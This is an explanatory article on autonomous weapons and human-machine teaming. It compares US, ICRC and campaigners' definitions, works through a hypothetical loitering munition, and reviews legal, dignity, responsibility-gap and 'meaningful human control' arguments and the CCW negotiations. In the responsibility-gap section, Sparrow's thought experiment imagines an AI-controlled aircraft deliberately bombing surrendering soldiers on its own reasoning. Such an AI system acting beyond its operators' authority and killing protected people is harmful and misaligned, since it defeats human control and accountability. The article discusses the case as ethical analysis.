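# Autonomous weapons and human-machine teaming: how much human control military AI needs

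## What autonomous weapons and human-machine teams are

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone switches it on, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. The person who switches it on knows what kind of object it will attack and within what area, but does not pick the specific target and usually cannot tell when it will strike. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mainly for defence. Guns on warships fire automatically at incoming missiles, and launchers on tanks destroy approaching rockets faster than a crew could react.

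*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes current use as fairly limited. Militaries mostly aim these weapons at missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as militaries invest in AI for targeting, drone swarms and weapons that search for targets. Governments, armed forces, humanitarian organisations and AI companies now disagree about how much of an attack a person must decide, and when.

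Part of the dispute over autonomous weapons comes from vocabulary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of them.

### The American definitions

Debates well outside the Pentagon use the US definitions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system in its glossary as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. The department first issued the directive in 2012, with the wording "a human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the version reissued in January 2023 dropped the word "human", but this seems to change nothing, since the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

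An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon that attacks unless somebody stops it. Its design lets operators stop an engagement, even after a malfunction, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Software may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer the missile, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. Even a homing missile that locks on after launch can qualify, but only if its crew follows procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker has only the chosen targets in view when it switches on.

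The directive's examples of a specific target group are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of target, or a model of tank, does not count. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, describes a hard case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. The wording may change, because in 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

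### An invented example

A hypothetical loitering munition makes the categories easier to apply. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. This one searches a 20 km by 20 km area for up to two hours and attacks vehicles whose radar emissions match a library of signals stored on board. Its targets would usually be the mobile radars of an air defence. Its operator can abort an attack by radio. The Israeli Harpy works on a similar principle, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

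The example weapon is autonomous under the US definitions because its operator has chosen a search area, a time limit and a list of radar types. The list describes a class of targets, which the directive expressly excludes from specific target groups. If the operator had first located one radar vehicle and sent the munition after that vehicle alone, the weapon would have been semi-autonomous on that flight.

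The example weapon is also operator-supervised because it has an abort command, provided the command can arrive in time to prevent unacceptable damage. An enemy could remove the operator's control by jamming the radio, but the weapon would probably still count as operator-supervised because the definition is based on its design.

### The Red Cross definition, and the case of the mine

The ICRC, too, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. According to its paper, a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The sensors can measure anything from heat, movement, shape or weight to a radio signal. None of this requires AI. Steering itself, or locking on to a target that someone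 has already defined, does not make a weapon autonomous.

The example weapon fits this definition as easily as the American one. Its receiver is the sensor and its library is the target profile.

The two texts treat landmines differently. A mine explodes when someone or something sets it off, without any further action by the soldier who laid it, and the ICRC counts it as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon. The American definition alone might cover mines too, but the directive excludes them from its scope. The directive sets out how US officials must design, test and approve new weapons, while the ICRC wants a treaty. Mines are one of its main precedents for one, because states first restricted anti-personnel mines and many later banned them.

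Sensor-fused munitions, which fire at vehicles their own sensors detect, are harder to classify. The ICRC lists them as autonomous weapons, but if a pilot drops them on a particular column of tanks, the American text would probably class them as semi-autonomous, because a person selected that specific target group.

### An attack, step by step

The kill chain is the military term for the sequence from finding a target to destroying it. Military writers divide it in various ways, but five steps are enough to show where people are involved.

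| Step | What a person may do | What happens with the example weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Find: a sensor picks up a possible target | Choose where, when and with what sensor to search | The operator has set the box and the two hours; the munition searches alone |
| Identify: establish what the object is | Check the sensor reading against other sources, such as patrols, maps or lists of protected sites | Software compares the emission with the library, which people compiled before the flight |
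| Decide: settle whether to attack this object now | Approve, refuse, wait or ask for more information | Nobody considers this particular vehicle; a match starts the attack |
| Strike: deliver the force | Abort or divert, if time and the radio link allow | The operator can abort |
| Assess: find out what the strike hit and whom it harmed | Study images, report civilian harm, change the settings or halt further attacks | The munition has blown up, so the operator needs another sensor to see the result |

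The American categories depend on who performs the third step, selecting the target. If an operator selects the target or the specific group of targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if software did all the finding and identifying.

In the example, people do most of their part before the first step, when they compile the library, draw the box, and judge that it is a reasonable place to release the weapon. From this, the ICRC concludes that every strike by an autonomous weapon is an attack that began when a person activated the weapon, because the law requires people to judge attacks and activation is the last moment at which they can. It acknowledges that others define an attack differently. Calling activation the last moment people can judge an attack is also slightly too strong for a weapon with an abort command, since the operator may still step in, but it is the last moment at which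 anyone has to make a judgment for the attack to go ahead.

### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe these arrangements with three informal labels. A person is in the loop if each attack needs their approval, on the loop if they can veto an attack, and out of the loop if they can neither approve nor veto one. The Congressional Research Service matches these labels to the US directive's semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous categories, respectively.

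Matching the "loop" labels to the directive's categories is useful but slightly inaccurate. The directive counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, and a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a whole formation after a single selection by its operator. The labels also have no official status in American policy. CSIS found that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears there, yet in 2021 an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements wrongly told the public that the policy required a person in the decision cycle.

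The same machine can carry two of these labels, depending on the orders its crew works under, so the labels don't describe the hardware itself. According to Just Security, the American defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target.

A more serious problem is that a label records whether someone has a button, not what that person knows when pressing it. Two imaginary officers illustrate this. The first approves forty strikes in an hour, with a minute and a half for each. Her only information is a screen showing a map symbol and the word "hostile", and her superiors expect her to keep up. The second spends a morning studying the area that the example weapon will search. He checks that it holds no civilian radars, that the roads are empty and that no friendly unit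 will enter it, and he cuts the flight from two hours to thirty minutes. After he launches the weapon, the radio link fails.

The second officer is out of the loop, but he has probably exercised more control over what gets destroyed than the first officer, who is in it. His choices ruled out most of the ways the attack could go wrong, while the first officer's approvals may have ruled out none.

US policy allows the second officer's kind of control. The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but don't have to control it manually.

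A good objection to relying on judgments made before launch is that they can go out of date. A bus may enter the target area ten minutes later. *Operationalising human control*, an essay on the military-education site Grounded Curiosity, takes the stricter view that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use. It argues that militaries may have to design and use autonomous systems at human speed, and that users need to understand both the weapon and the place where they use it. It also cites a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which counts limits on the type of target among the necessary controls. A commander sets such limits before launch, so the two positions are closer than they seem. They differ over how long a judgment remains valid.

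Timing matters just as much for a veto. Suppose the example weapon detects a radar from 5 km away and flies at 50 metres per second. Its operator then has 100 seconds to notice the alert, identify the vehicle and anything near it, and send the abort. That may be plenty with a live video feed and one munition in the air, but being on the loop gives an operator little control over twelve munitions without video.

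### Piloted drones and decision-support systems

People often confuse two other technologies with autonomous weapons. One is the remotely piloted drone, which an operator controls from somewhere else. Such a drone may leave decisions about targeting and force entirely to a human, as the Turkish news channel Anews notes in an explainer. The pilot's distance from the aircraft does not affect whether the weapon is autonomous. A software update could make the drone autonomous, for instance by letting it select a target by itself when the radio link drops.

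The other is the decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets for people to consider but does not attack them. The ICRC's paper on autonomous weapons excludes such tools. The distinction is clear in principle but may be less so in a headquarters, because the first officer in the comparison above could be using such a system. If staff accept each proposal within seconds, the software has in effect compiled the target list, even though a person formally selected every target.

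Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for newer AI systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. According to Just Security, these systems do not clearly fit the American definitions, which are based on the weapon rather than the software around it.

### What makes a team

Human-machine teaming means dividing a task between people and machines so that each can follow, predict and redirect the other. The machine does this with software that tracks the plan and the operator's instructions and alerts the operator when the situation no longer fits them.

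Supervision alone is more limited than this, because a supervisor only watches and can call a halt. The operator of the example weapon can abort the attack but can't otherwise correct the search. A second version of the same munition could report which emission it has matched, how close the match is and how long remains before it dives. The operator could respond by shrinking the search box, removing a radar type from the library or ordering the munition to keep circling. If a match were doubtful, the munition would display a question on the operator's screen and hold off until the operator answered. This version would have the same warhead and sensor, but the operator could adjust the attack as well as stop it.

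The Department of Defense directive has no glossary entry for teaming. Some of its requirements resemble teaming and are useful, but a weapon that an operator only supervises could meet all of them. The interface must make clear to trained operators which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must break off or obtain further input from an operator.

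Teaming has a drawback too, because it needs a working radio link and time to use it. The Congressional Research Service explains that one of the main military reasons for wanting autonomous weapons is to operate where communications are poor or absent. The second version of the munition would be at its weakest in those conditions.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Its duties fall on people, and a commander cannot transfer them to a machine. Three rules cover the main duties in conducting attacks.

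Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering are also protected. Some objects, such as military radars, are military by nature. A school or a bridge becomes a military objective only through its use or purpose, and may stop being one an hour later. The ICRC therefore wants autonomous weapons limited to targets whose legal status is unlikely to change between activation and strike. The example weapon does fairly well on this test, as long as its library never matches a civilian radar.

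Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. No formula can decide this, so somebody has to weigh the harm against the advantage. A radar vehicle sends out the same signals whether it is alone on a hill or beside a block of flats, and the example weapon has no sensor that could distinguish the two situations.

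The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians. They must verify the target, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The example weapon's operator can use the abort command to meet the last of these duties, but only if the operator can see what is happening on the ground.

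The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target. The ICRC therefore concludes that the user must judge in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and time it is active, allowing for changes that a reasonable person could foresee. For the example weapon, the user would have to judge strikes on any vehicle with a matching signal, anywhere in 400 square kilometres, at any moment in two hours. An officer could perhaps do this for an empty desert, but it is hard to see how they could do it for a city.

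## The arguments over how much human control weapons need

Most people who argue about autonomous weapons would accept that an officer can judge strikes in advance far better over an empty desert than over a city. They disagree about whether choosing a suitable area is enough control, or whether a person also has to decide on each attack.

### Whether a machine can make legal judgments

Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross both argue for stricter control from the law of armed conflict, but they start from different premises.

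Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to obey the law because distinction and proportionality depend on understanding people. Enemy fighters often wear no uniform, so an attacker has to infer from behaviour who is fighting. The report argues that a machine without emotions or cultural knowledge can't read such behaviour reliably, and can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage in a situation its programmers never anticipated. Human Rights Watch finds it implausible that any future autonomous weapon could comply.

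The second premise is a forecast about what software will never do, and such forecasts have often been wrong. The first premise doesn't cover every target, because a radar on a hilltop has no intentions to interpret. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British NGO Article 36, quotes a 2011 doctrine note in which the Ministry of Defence called some autonomous operation "probably achievable now" against easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings. The argument from ability is therefore strong against weapons that target people but weak against the example weapon, unless civilians are near the radar.

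The ICRC argues that users must judge every possible strike before activating a weapon, which they can do only under tight limits on targets, area and time. It follows that nobody can lawfully use a weapon whose effects they can't understand or predict. The ICRC compares using one to firing blind. It is referring to weapons whose machine-learning software can change how they work after launch, and to complex swarms, whose behaviour can emerge from interactions that nobody programmed. Better technology alone would not resolve this objection, but the ICRC's reasoning is still compatible with quite a lot of autonomy.

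A critic could reply that every weapon is unpredictable to some degree. Gunners rely on the known spread of artillery shells, and a commander could rely on a swarm's error rate in the same way if tests established how often it hits the wrong object in a certain kind of terrain. The best answer is probably that an enemy can deceive a sensor but can't do much about the spread of a shell. The ICRC points out that hacking, spoofing and decoys make these weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime. If somebody put a transmitter that imitates an air-defence radar next to a clinic, the example weapon would dive at the transmitter.

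Article 36 objects more radically to treating proportionality as a problem for software to solve at all. It argues that people have to decide when civilian harm becomes excessive, because no fact settles it, and that they develop the law by making these decisions and arguing about them. A machine could at most apply a threshold that someone chose earlier. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out autonomous weapons in places where proportionality hardly arises.

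### Death by algorithm

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and the philosopher Peter Asaro both argued in the early 2010s that killing by machine is wrong even if the attack is accurate and a soldier could lawfully have made it. In their view, anyone who takes a life must at least be capable of recognising what a life is worth. A machine can't do this because it only compares sensor readings with a profile, so letting it select and kill a person is an affront to that person's dignity. Heyns also thought that delegating the decision removes the moment in which a human might hold back. Human Rights Watch adds that target profiles reduce people to data points.

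The obvious reply is that people already die in war without anyone considering them as individuals. A gunner who shells a map coordinate knows nothing about the people there, and a soldier who lays a mine knows even less. The philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts that the argument also condemns mines. In *Killer Robots* (2007), which shares its title with the NGO's paper, he argues that people who use mines take no responsibility for who dies, and so show contempt for individual lives. It would be harder to say the same about all artillery.

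If an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaced, refusing to use it on grounds of dignity would mean more civilian deaths, and those killed might not have shared the principle. This objection seems hard to answer, but defenders of dignity don't need to answer it until somebody shows that such a weapon would kill fewer civilians.

The example weapon's profile describes a radar signal rather than a person, but the weapon still kills the crew in the vehicle. The ICRC wants to prohibit weapons that target humans directly and only restrict the rest, and Human Rights Watch makes a similar distinction. The distinction is sensible for legal reasons, because a radar's status is more stable than a person's. The dignity argument alone supports it much less well, because nobody considered the radar crew as individuals either.

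### Frightened soldiers and calm machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), answered the argument about human qualities by pointing out that soldiers commit many of their crimes out of fear, anger, exhaustion or a desire for revenge. A robot has none of these, and because it doesn't need to protect itself, it can wait until it has positively identified a target. Robots could therefore come to obey the law better than people do, which would give armies a moral reason to use them. Arkin presented this as a research goal that had not yet been achieved. His design included an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned use of force against the rules and blocks any that would break them.

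People still make versions of this claim. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes how fatigue, distress and overload slow drone pilots and cause them to make errors. Because AI doesn't tire, its advocates conclude that it would make war more humane.

But emotions also restrain people. Human Rights Watch cites a natural human inhibition against killing, which a machine would lack just as it would lack anger. And many errors have nothing to do with emotion. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) retells the case of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. It got good results because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them. A weapon with a similar flaw, even one without emotions, would repeat its mistake every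 time the background misled it, and so would every copy.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), an American veteran, argues for human judgment from one of his own mistakes. He was leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, and he authorised them to fire. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he thinks letting software make the decision would be a mistake, because in close combat someone has to work out what people intend. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and he doesn't think more data and computing power will enable software to tell which. He accepts that autonomous weapons may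 work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

This story is an odd basis for the case, since human judgment had every advantage that day and still failed. Arkin could cite it too. But it suggests that the useful comparison is between a soldier alone, a machine alone and a soldier whom a machine can warn. Arkin's governor, which only withholds fire, would fit the last arrangement well without requiring anyone to give up control.

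### Whether existing law is enough

In 2013 the legal scholar Michael Schmitt answered the campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons. He distinguished an unlawful weapon from an unlawful use of a lawful one. A weapon is not unlawful in itself if its user can, in some setting, direct it at military targets and limit its effects. Even a weapon that can't tell a soldier from a civilian meets that test, because someone could use it in a remote desert or far out at sea. A commander who used it in a town would already be breaking the law, so on this view a ban would only prevent the lawful uses.

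The ICRC applies a more demanding test, under which a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all normal or expected circumstances. The example weapon could pass both tests if a manufacturer builds it and an army buys it for deserts, but if the army expects to use it around towns, it could pass Schmitt's test and fail the ICRC's.

Britain took a position close to Schmitt's. A Foreign Office minister told Parliament in 2013 that existing law was sufficient and that the government had no plans to call for a ban. The 2011 doctrine note went further. It described a drone that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor, and said that letting the drone fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step". According to the note, this would be entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly.

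Article 36 replied that Britain should support a treaty banning attacks without meaningful human control, whether or not existing law already forbids them. The treaty would make any existing ban explicit, and if there is no such ban, that is a further reason to have the treaty. Schmitt's side can answer that the law forbids some of these attacks and allows others, and that a general prohibition would ban both. But this leaves officers to work out for themselves which attacks the law allows, and outsiders can't easily check whether they are right, since Britain publishes neither its weapons reviews nor its rules of engagement.

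The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. In a later Article 36 paper, *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response?*, Moyes (2020) found that British statements contained useful but scattered detail about human control, alongside a formal position that no new law was necessary.

### Speed, swarms and jamming

The most practical argument against strict control is that people take too long. An anti-ship missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears 15 km away gives the crew 50 seconds to respond. If twenty arrive together, the crew has two and a half seconds for each, and nobody can examine and approve twenty shots that quickly. People also can't approve a shot over a radio link that the enemy has jammed. Opponents of strict control conclude that armed forces that insist on human approval will lose to those that don't.

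Sparrow, who opposes the weapons, had already set out most of this in 2007. He expected air combat to become too fast for human reactions, and enemies to attack the communications that human oversight depends on. He also argued that once one country could field weapons that need no oversight, every other country would have a powerful incentive to follow. He therefore thought a rule requiring human approval would hold only in the short to medium term.

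The premises are true for missile defence, but they support only a narrow conclusion. A ship's crew can't approve each shot, but they can decide when the gun is on and which sector it covers, and they can switch it off. The gun fires at missiles, which have nobody inside. None of this applies easily to the example weapon. A radar vehicle is not flying at anyone, and an operator usually has more than two and a half seconds to decide. The vehicle may still switch off its radar and drive away, so a slow decision can mean a missed opportunity and perhaps the loss of an aircraft later.

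Jamming is a harder case because it can cut the link between a munition and its operator. The munition can then return, ditch itself, attack only what an operator has already selected, or keep searching for targets on its own. Engineers choose which of these it does, and jamming doesn't force them to pick the last. But advocates of strict control should admit that the other options have a drawback, since an enemy with a good jammer could neutralise a whole fleet of munitions that need human approval.

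The incentives behind the arms race Sparrow describes also give countries a reason to restrict themselves jointly, since each gives up less if its rivals do too. The obstacle is verifying that countries comply. If a software update can remove the approval step, an inspector will learn very little from looking at the aircraft.

### The responsibility gap

Sparrow's own argument is about blame. He imagines an aircraft under the control of a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have surrendered. There is no malfunction. The machine has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Who should stand trial? The argument runs:

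1. Armed forces can fight justly only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths they cause.
2. When an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime, the candidates are the programmer, the commander and the machine.
3. None of them can fairly take the blame.
4. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

The first premise rests on respect for the enemy. If nobody is responsible for killing them, Sparrow writes, we treat them like vermin. Their relatives are also entitled to know who killed them and why, and without a responsible person, nobody could prosecute war crimes.

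He spends most of his effort defending the third premise. Programmers who warned the buyers about the weapon's limits have passed the risk on to them. And if the machine learns from experience, blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The more a weapon chooses its own targets, as these weapons are meant to, the less its commander controls, so the commander is harder to blame than an artillery officer whose shells land in the wrong place. Blaming the machine makes sense only if it can be punished, and for that it must be able to suffer in a way that would move us. A machine like that would be a person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using machines to spare soldiers.

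Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that the adults who send them don't control what they do, but not enough to bear the blame themselves.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), a reply in the same journal, rejects this picture as incoherent, arguing that a machine can't make genuine decisions and yet bear no responsibility for them. One could answer that Sparrow's child soldiers seem to do just that. But the comparison also weakens his argument. Recruiting children under fifteen is a war crime, and the adults who put weapons in their hands are legally responsible, so there is no gap in responsibility.

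Sparrow also limits his argument to machines that learn and form goals of their own, and he says that fire-and-forget weapons raise no new ethical questions. The example weapon is much closer to the artillery shell than to those machines, because it compares signals with a fixed list.

*How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, recommends looking at how lawyers have handled similar problems. Courts have long dealt with people who cause harm by directing others, and the legal scholar Neha Jain has surveyed the doctrines they use.

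Command responsibility, the best-known basis for holding commanders liable, applies when superiors knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine doesn't literally fit a machine, because a crime requires a guilty mind, so the weapon has committed no crime for the superior to answer for. Often the doctrine isn't needed, though, because an officer who launches a weapon knowing it will hit civilians is the perpetrator. The harder case is an officer who knew of a serious risk and took it. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians, but the statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge. Such an officer might therefore escape conviction at the International Criminal Court but still face a court-martial at home.

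State responsibility covers more harm than individual responsibility but does less to identify who is at fault. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever weapon they use, and owes reparation for violations even if no individual is guilty. This helps settle who should pay, but it doesn't satisfy Sparrow's first premise, and foreign victims can rarely sue a state in another country's courts.

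Designers and manufacturers are at fault if they test carelessly or conceal a defect. Human Rights Watch warns of legal obstacles to civil claims against them. A large one in American law comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the Supreme Court protected contractors who build equipment to reasonably precise specifications that the government approved, as long as they disclose the dangers they know about. Some philosophers have suggested that a senior official could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. That would guarantee a defendant, but the official might not deserve the blame.

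The remaining responsibility gap is much smaller than Sparrow claimed, because an officer who launches a weapon whose effects they can't predict has already failed in the duty to judge its strikes in advance. The officer has complete control over the launch, so blaming them for it isn't unfair.

 

Part of the remaining gap consists of accidents, meaning harm that nobody could have foreseen after everyone took proper care. Sparrow accepts that wars contain accidents and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame, so how much this part of the gap matters to his objection depends on how often such accidents would occur.

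The more troubling part comes from divided knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a system's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the system because they were poorly trained. As a result, no one both understands the system and expects to answer for it. Distance from the act may make this worse by creating what Zampaglione and colleagues call a "moral buffer". Training and honest documentation could fix much of the problem.

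Requiring human approval for each attack would not end the reliance on software to identify targets. Sparrow notes that a fighter pilot who fires at an icon relies on the software that labelled it hostile. An officer who approves forty strikes an hour relies on software in the same way.

### Article 36's proposal

Campaigners wanted a standard that such an officer would fail, and "meaningful human control" became its name. Article 36's 2013 paper asks for it over every individual attack. It accepts that someone will always set some parameters for an autonomous weapon, but says that this alone is not enough. Its minimum requirements are:

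- **Information.** The operator and the planners need adequate knowledge of the target area, the reason why any specific object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the attack.
- **Action.** A human operator must start the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

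One attack may include several target objects, but human control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need their own timely consideration.

If the attack begins at activation, as the Red Cross holds, the example weapon does reasonably well on action, because an officer can answer for the launch. It fails on information, because nobody learns before the munition dives why it matched a specific vehicle. The version that reports its match and waits for an answer would do much better. A single munition with one warhead avoids the problem of multiple attacks, but a dozen spread over 400 square kilometres probably would not.

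The standard has since become more flexible. Human Rights Watch now describes meaningful human control as a combination of components, including an operator who understands the system, predictable technology, the ability to intervene, and limits on targets, area and time. The example weapon might meet that description if its box were small enough and its flight short enough.

### Tracking and tracing

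Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, thought that neither engineers nor policy-makers could use the phrase "meaningful human control" without a theory behind it. They took one from the debate on free will. According to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An addict's craving may fail the first test, and a brainwashed person's choices fail the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and its users as one such process, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

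The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, across a range of possible situations and not just the one that occurs. It must correctly detect whether there are children at the target, and its behaviour must change if the facts give its users a reason to hold fire. The wolf classifier fails this condition because it would label a husky in the snow a wolf.

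Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justly hold them responsible for it. This person need not be present when the weapon strikes. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to make choices at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

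Whether the example weapon meets the tracking condition depends on where it is used. The officer wants to destroy air-defence radars and would hold off if a bus stopped beside one. The munition responds to the first reason, as long as no civilian radar or decoy matches the library. It doesn't respond to the second at all, so it clearly fails the condition over a city.

Over the desert, the officer has checked the roads and shortened the flight, so a bus is unlikely to appear. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow this kind of solution, suggesting that separate lanes could keep a self-driving car under control even if it can't cope with cyclists. A strict reader might object that a classifier shown wolves only in snow is still detecting snow. The reply has to be that the whole arrangement, including the officer who chose the place, does the tracking, rather than the munition alone, and that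 it works only while the officer's information stays true.

To see how tracing can fail, suppose an engineer knows that the library sometimes confuses an older military radar with a civilian weather radar, but assumes that users will avoid areas with weather stations. The officer expects to answer for the strike but has never heard of the problem. Neither of them meets the condition, so the weapon is not under human control even before it is launched. Telling the officer about the problem would be enough to fix this.

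Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a middle position between two earlier ones. Asaro thinks a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda argues that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's existing targeting procedures, even if nobody is involved at the moment of attack. They agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubt that following a procedure guarantees understanding. A general would have to know, among other things, how the weapon performs in the terrain where it is used, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the staff could deactivate it at once.

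Under this theory, having control over a weapon doesn't make an attack right. Its authors acknowledge that a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions. They also leave open whose reasons are relevant and how much responsiveness is sufficient. People who disagree about proportionality will disagree about whether a weapon is under control.

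### What each standard would forbid

The American standard requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate depends on the weapon and its use, and the standard sets no fixed minimum. It would rule out a weapon whose users had no way to judge what it would do. Beyond that, the officials who apply the standard decide what it requires.

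The table compares likely verdicts. They are interpretations, since none of the standards comes with a list of cases.

| Case | US phrase | Article 36, 2013 | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun firing automatically at missiles, crew watching | Allows | Unclear; depends on the limits on time and place | Allow, if the crew understand the gun |
| Example weapon, checked desert, thirty minutes | Allows | Forbids, for lack of information on the specific target | Allow, if the officer knows the library's weaknesses |
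| Example weapon, city, two hours | Does not clearly forbid, though the law of armed conflict very probably does | Forbids | Forbid; the weapon can't respond to nearby civilians |
| Officer approving forty map symbols an hour | Probably allows | Forbids, for lack of information | Forbid, unless someone understands how the software picks targets and it responds to civilians |

Even in the last row, where a person approves every strike, the two philosophical and campaigning standards are stricter than the others. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to the UK Parliament, explains that a debate about "fully autonomous" weapons can miss such cases, because giving AI more functions, but not all of them, may already reduce human control to a morally unacceptable level.

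The American phrase may be losing force. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Defense Department memo on AI from January 2026 "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment while giving priority to rapid adoption. "Apparently" is Human Rights Watch's word, and a memo about adopting AI faster does not necessarily change the directive. If Human Rights Watch is right, American commanders would depend much more on the existing law of armed conflict to determine when a person has to decide, roughly as Schmitt recommended.

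## What states have agreed internationally

Since 2014, governments have discussed whether to write a standard of human control into international law. In September 2026 they agreed for the first time on a description of autonomous weapons, and on a statement that people must exercise judgment over their use. Neither is legally binding. In November they gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether it will be a treaty.

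### How the CCW works

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty from 1980 with 128 parties. Its rules on specific weapons are in separate protocols, which cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and a few others. Each party chooses which protocols to accept, but must accept at least two. Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want a new protocol.

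The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, describes this as an effective veto for every state. A new protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, but a state that did not plan to join could still stop the others from adopting it within the CCW. The parties last adopted a new protocol in 2003, on explosive remnants of war.

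But the rule also keeps the countries that build these weapons in the negotiations. If a measure passes, the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have at least chosen not to block it.

### From the first talks to the 2026 report

Experts met informally each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running history of the talks. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, and in 2019 adopted eleven guiding principles from its work. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people stay responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They don't specify how much control a person needs.

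The next review conference, in December 2021, ended without treaty negotiations. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the group concluded in 2023 that states must not deploy any system that can't comply with international law, and should limit the types of target that autonomous weapons can engage and the duration and scope of their operations.

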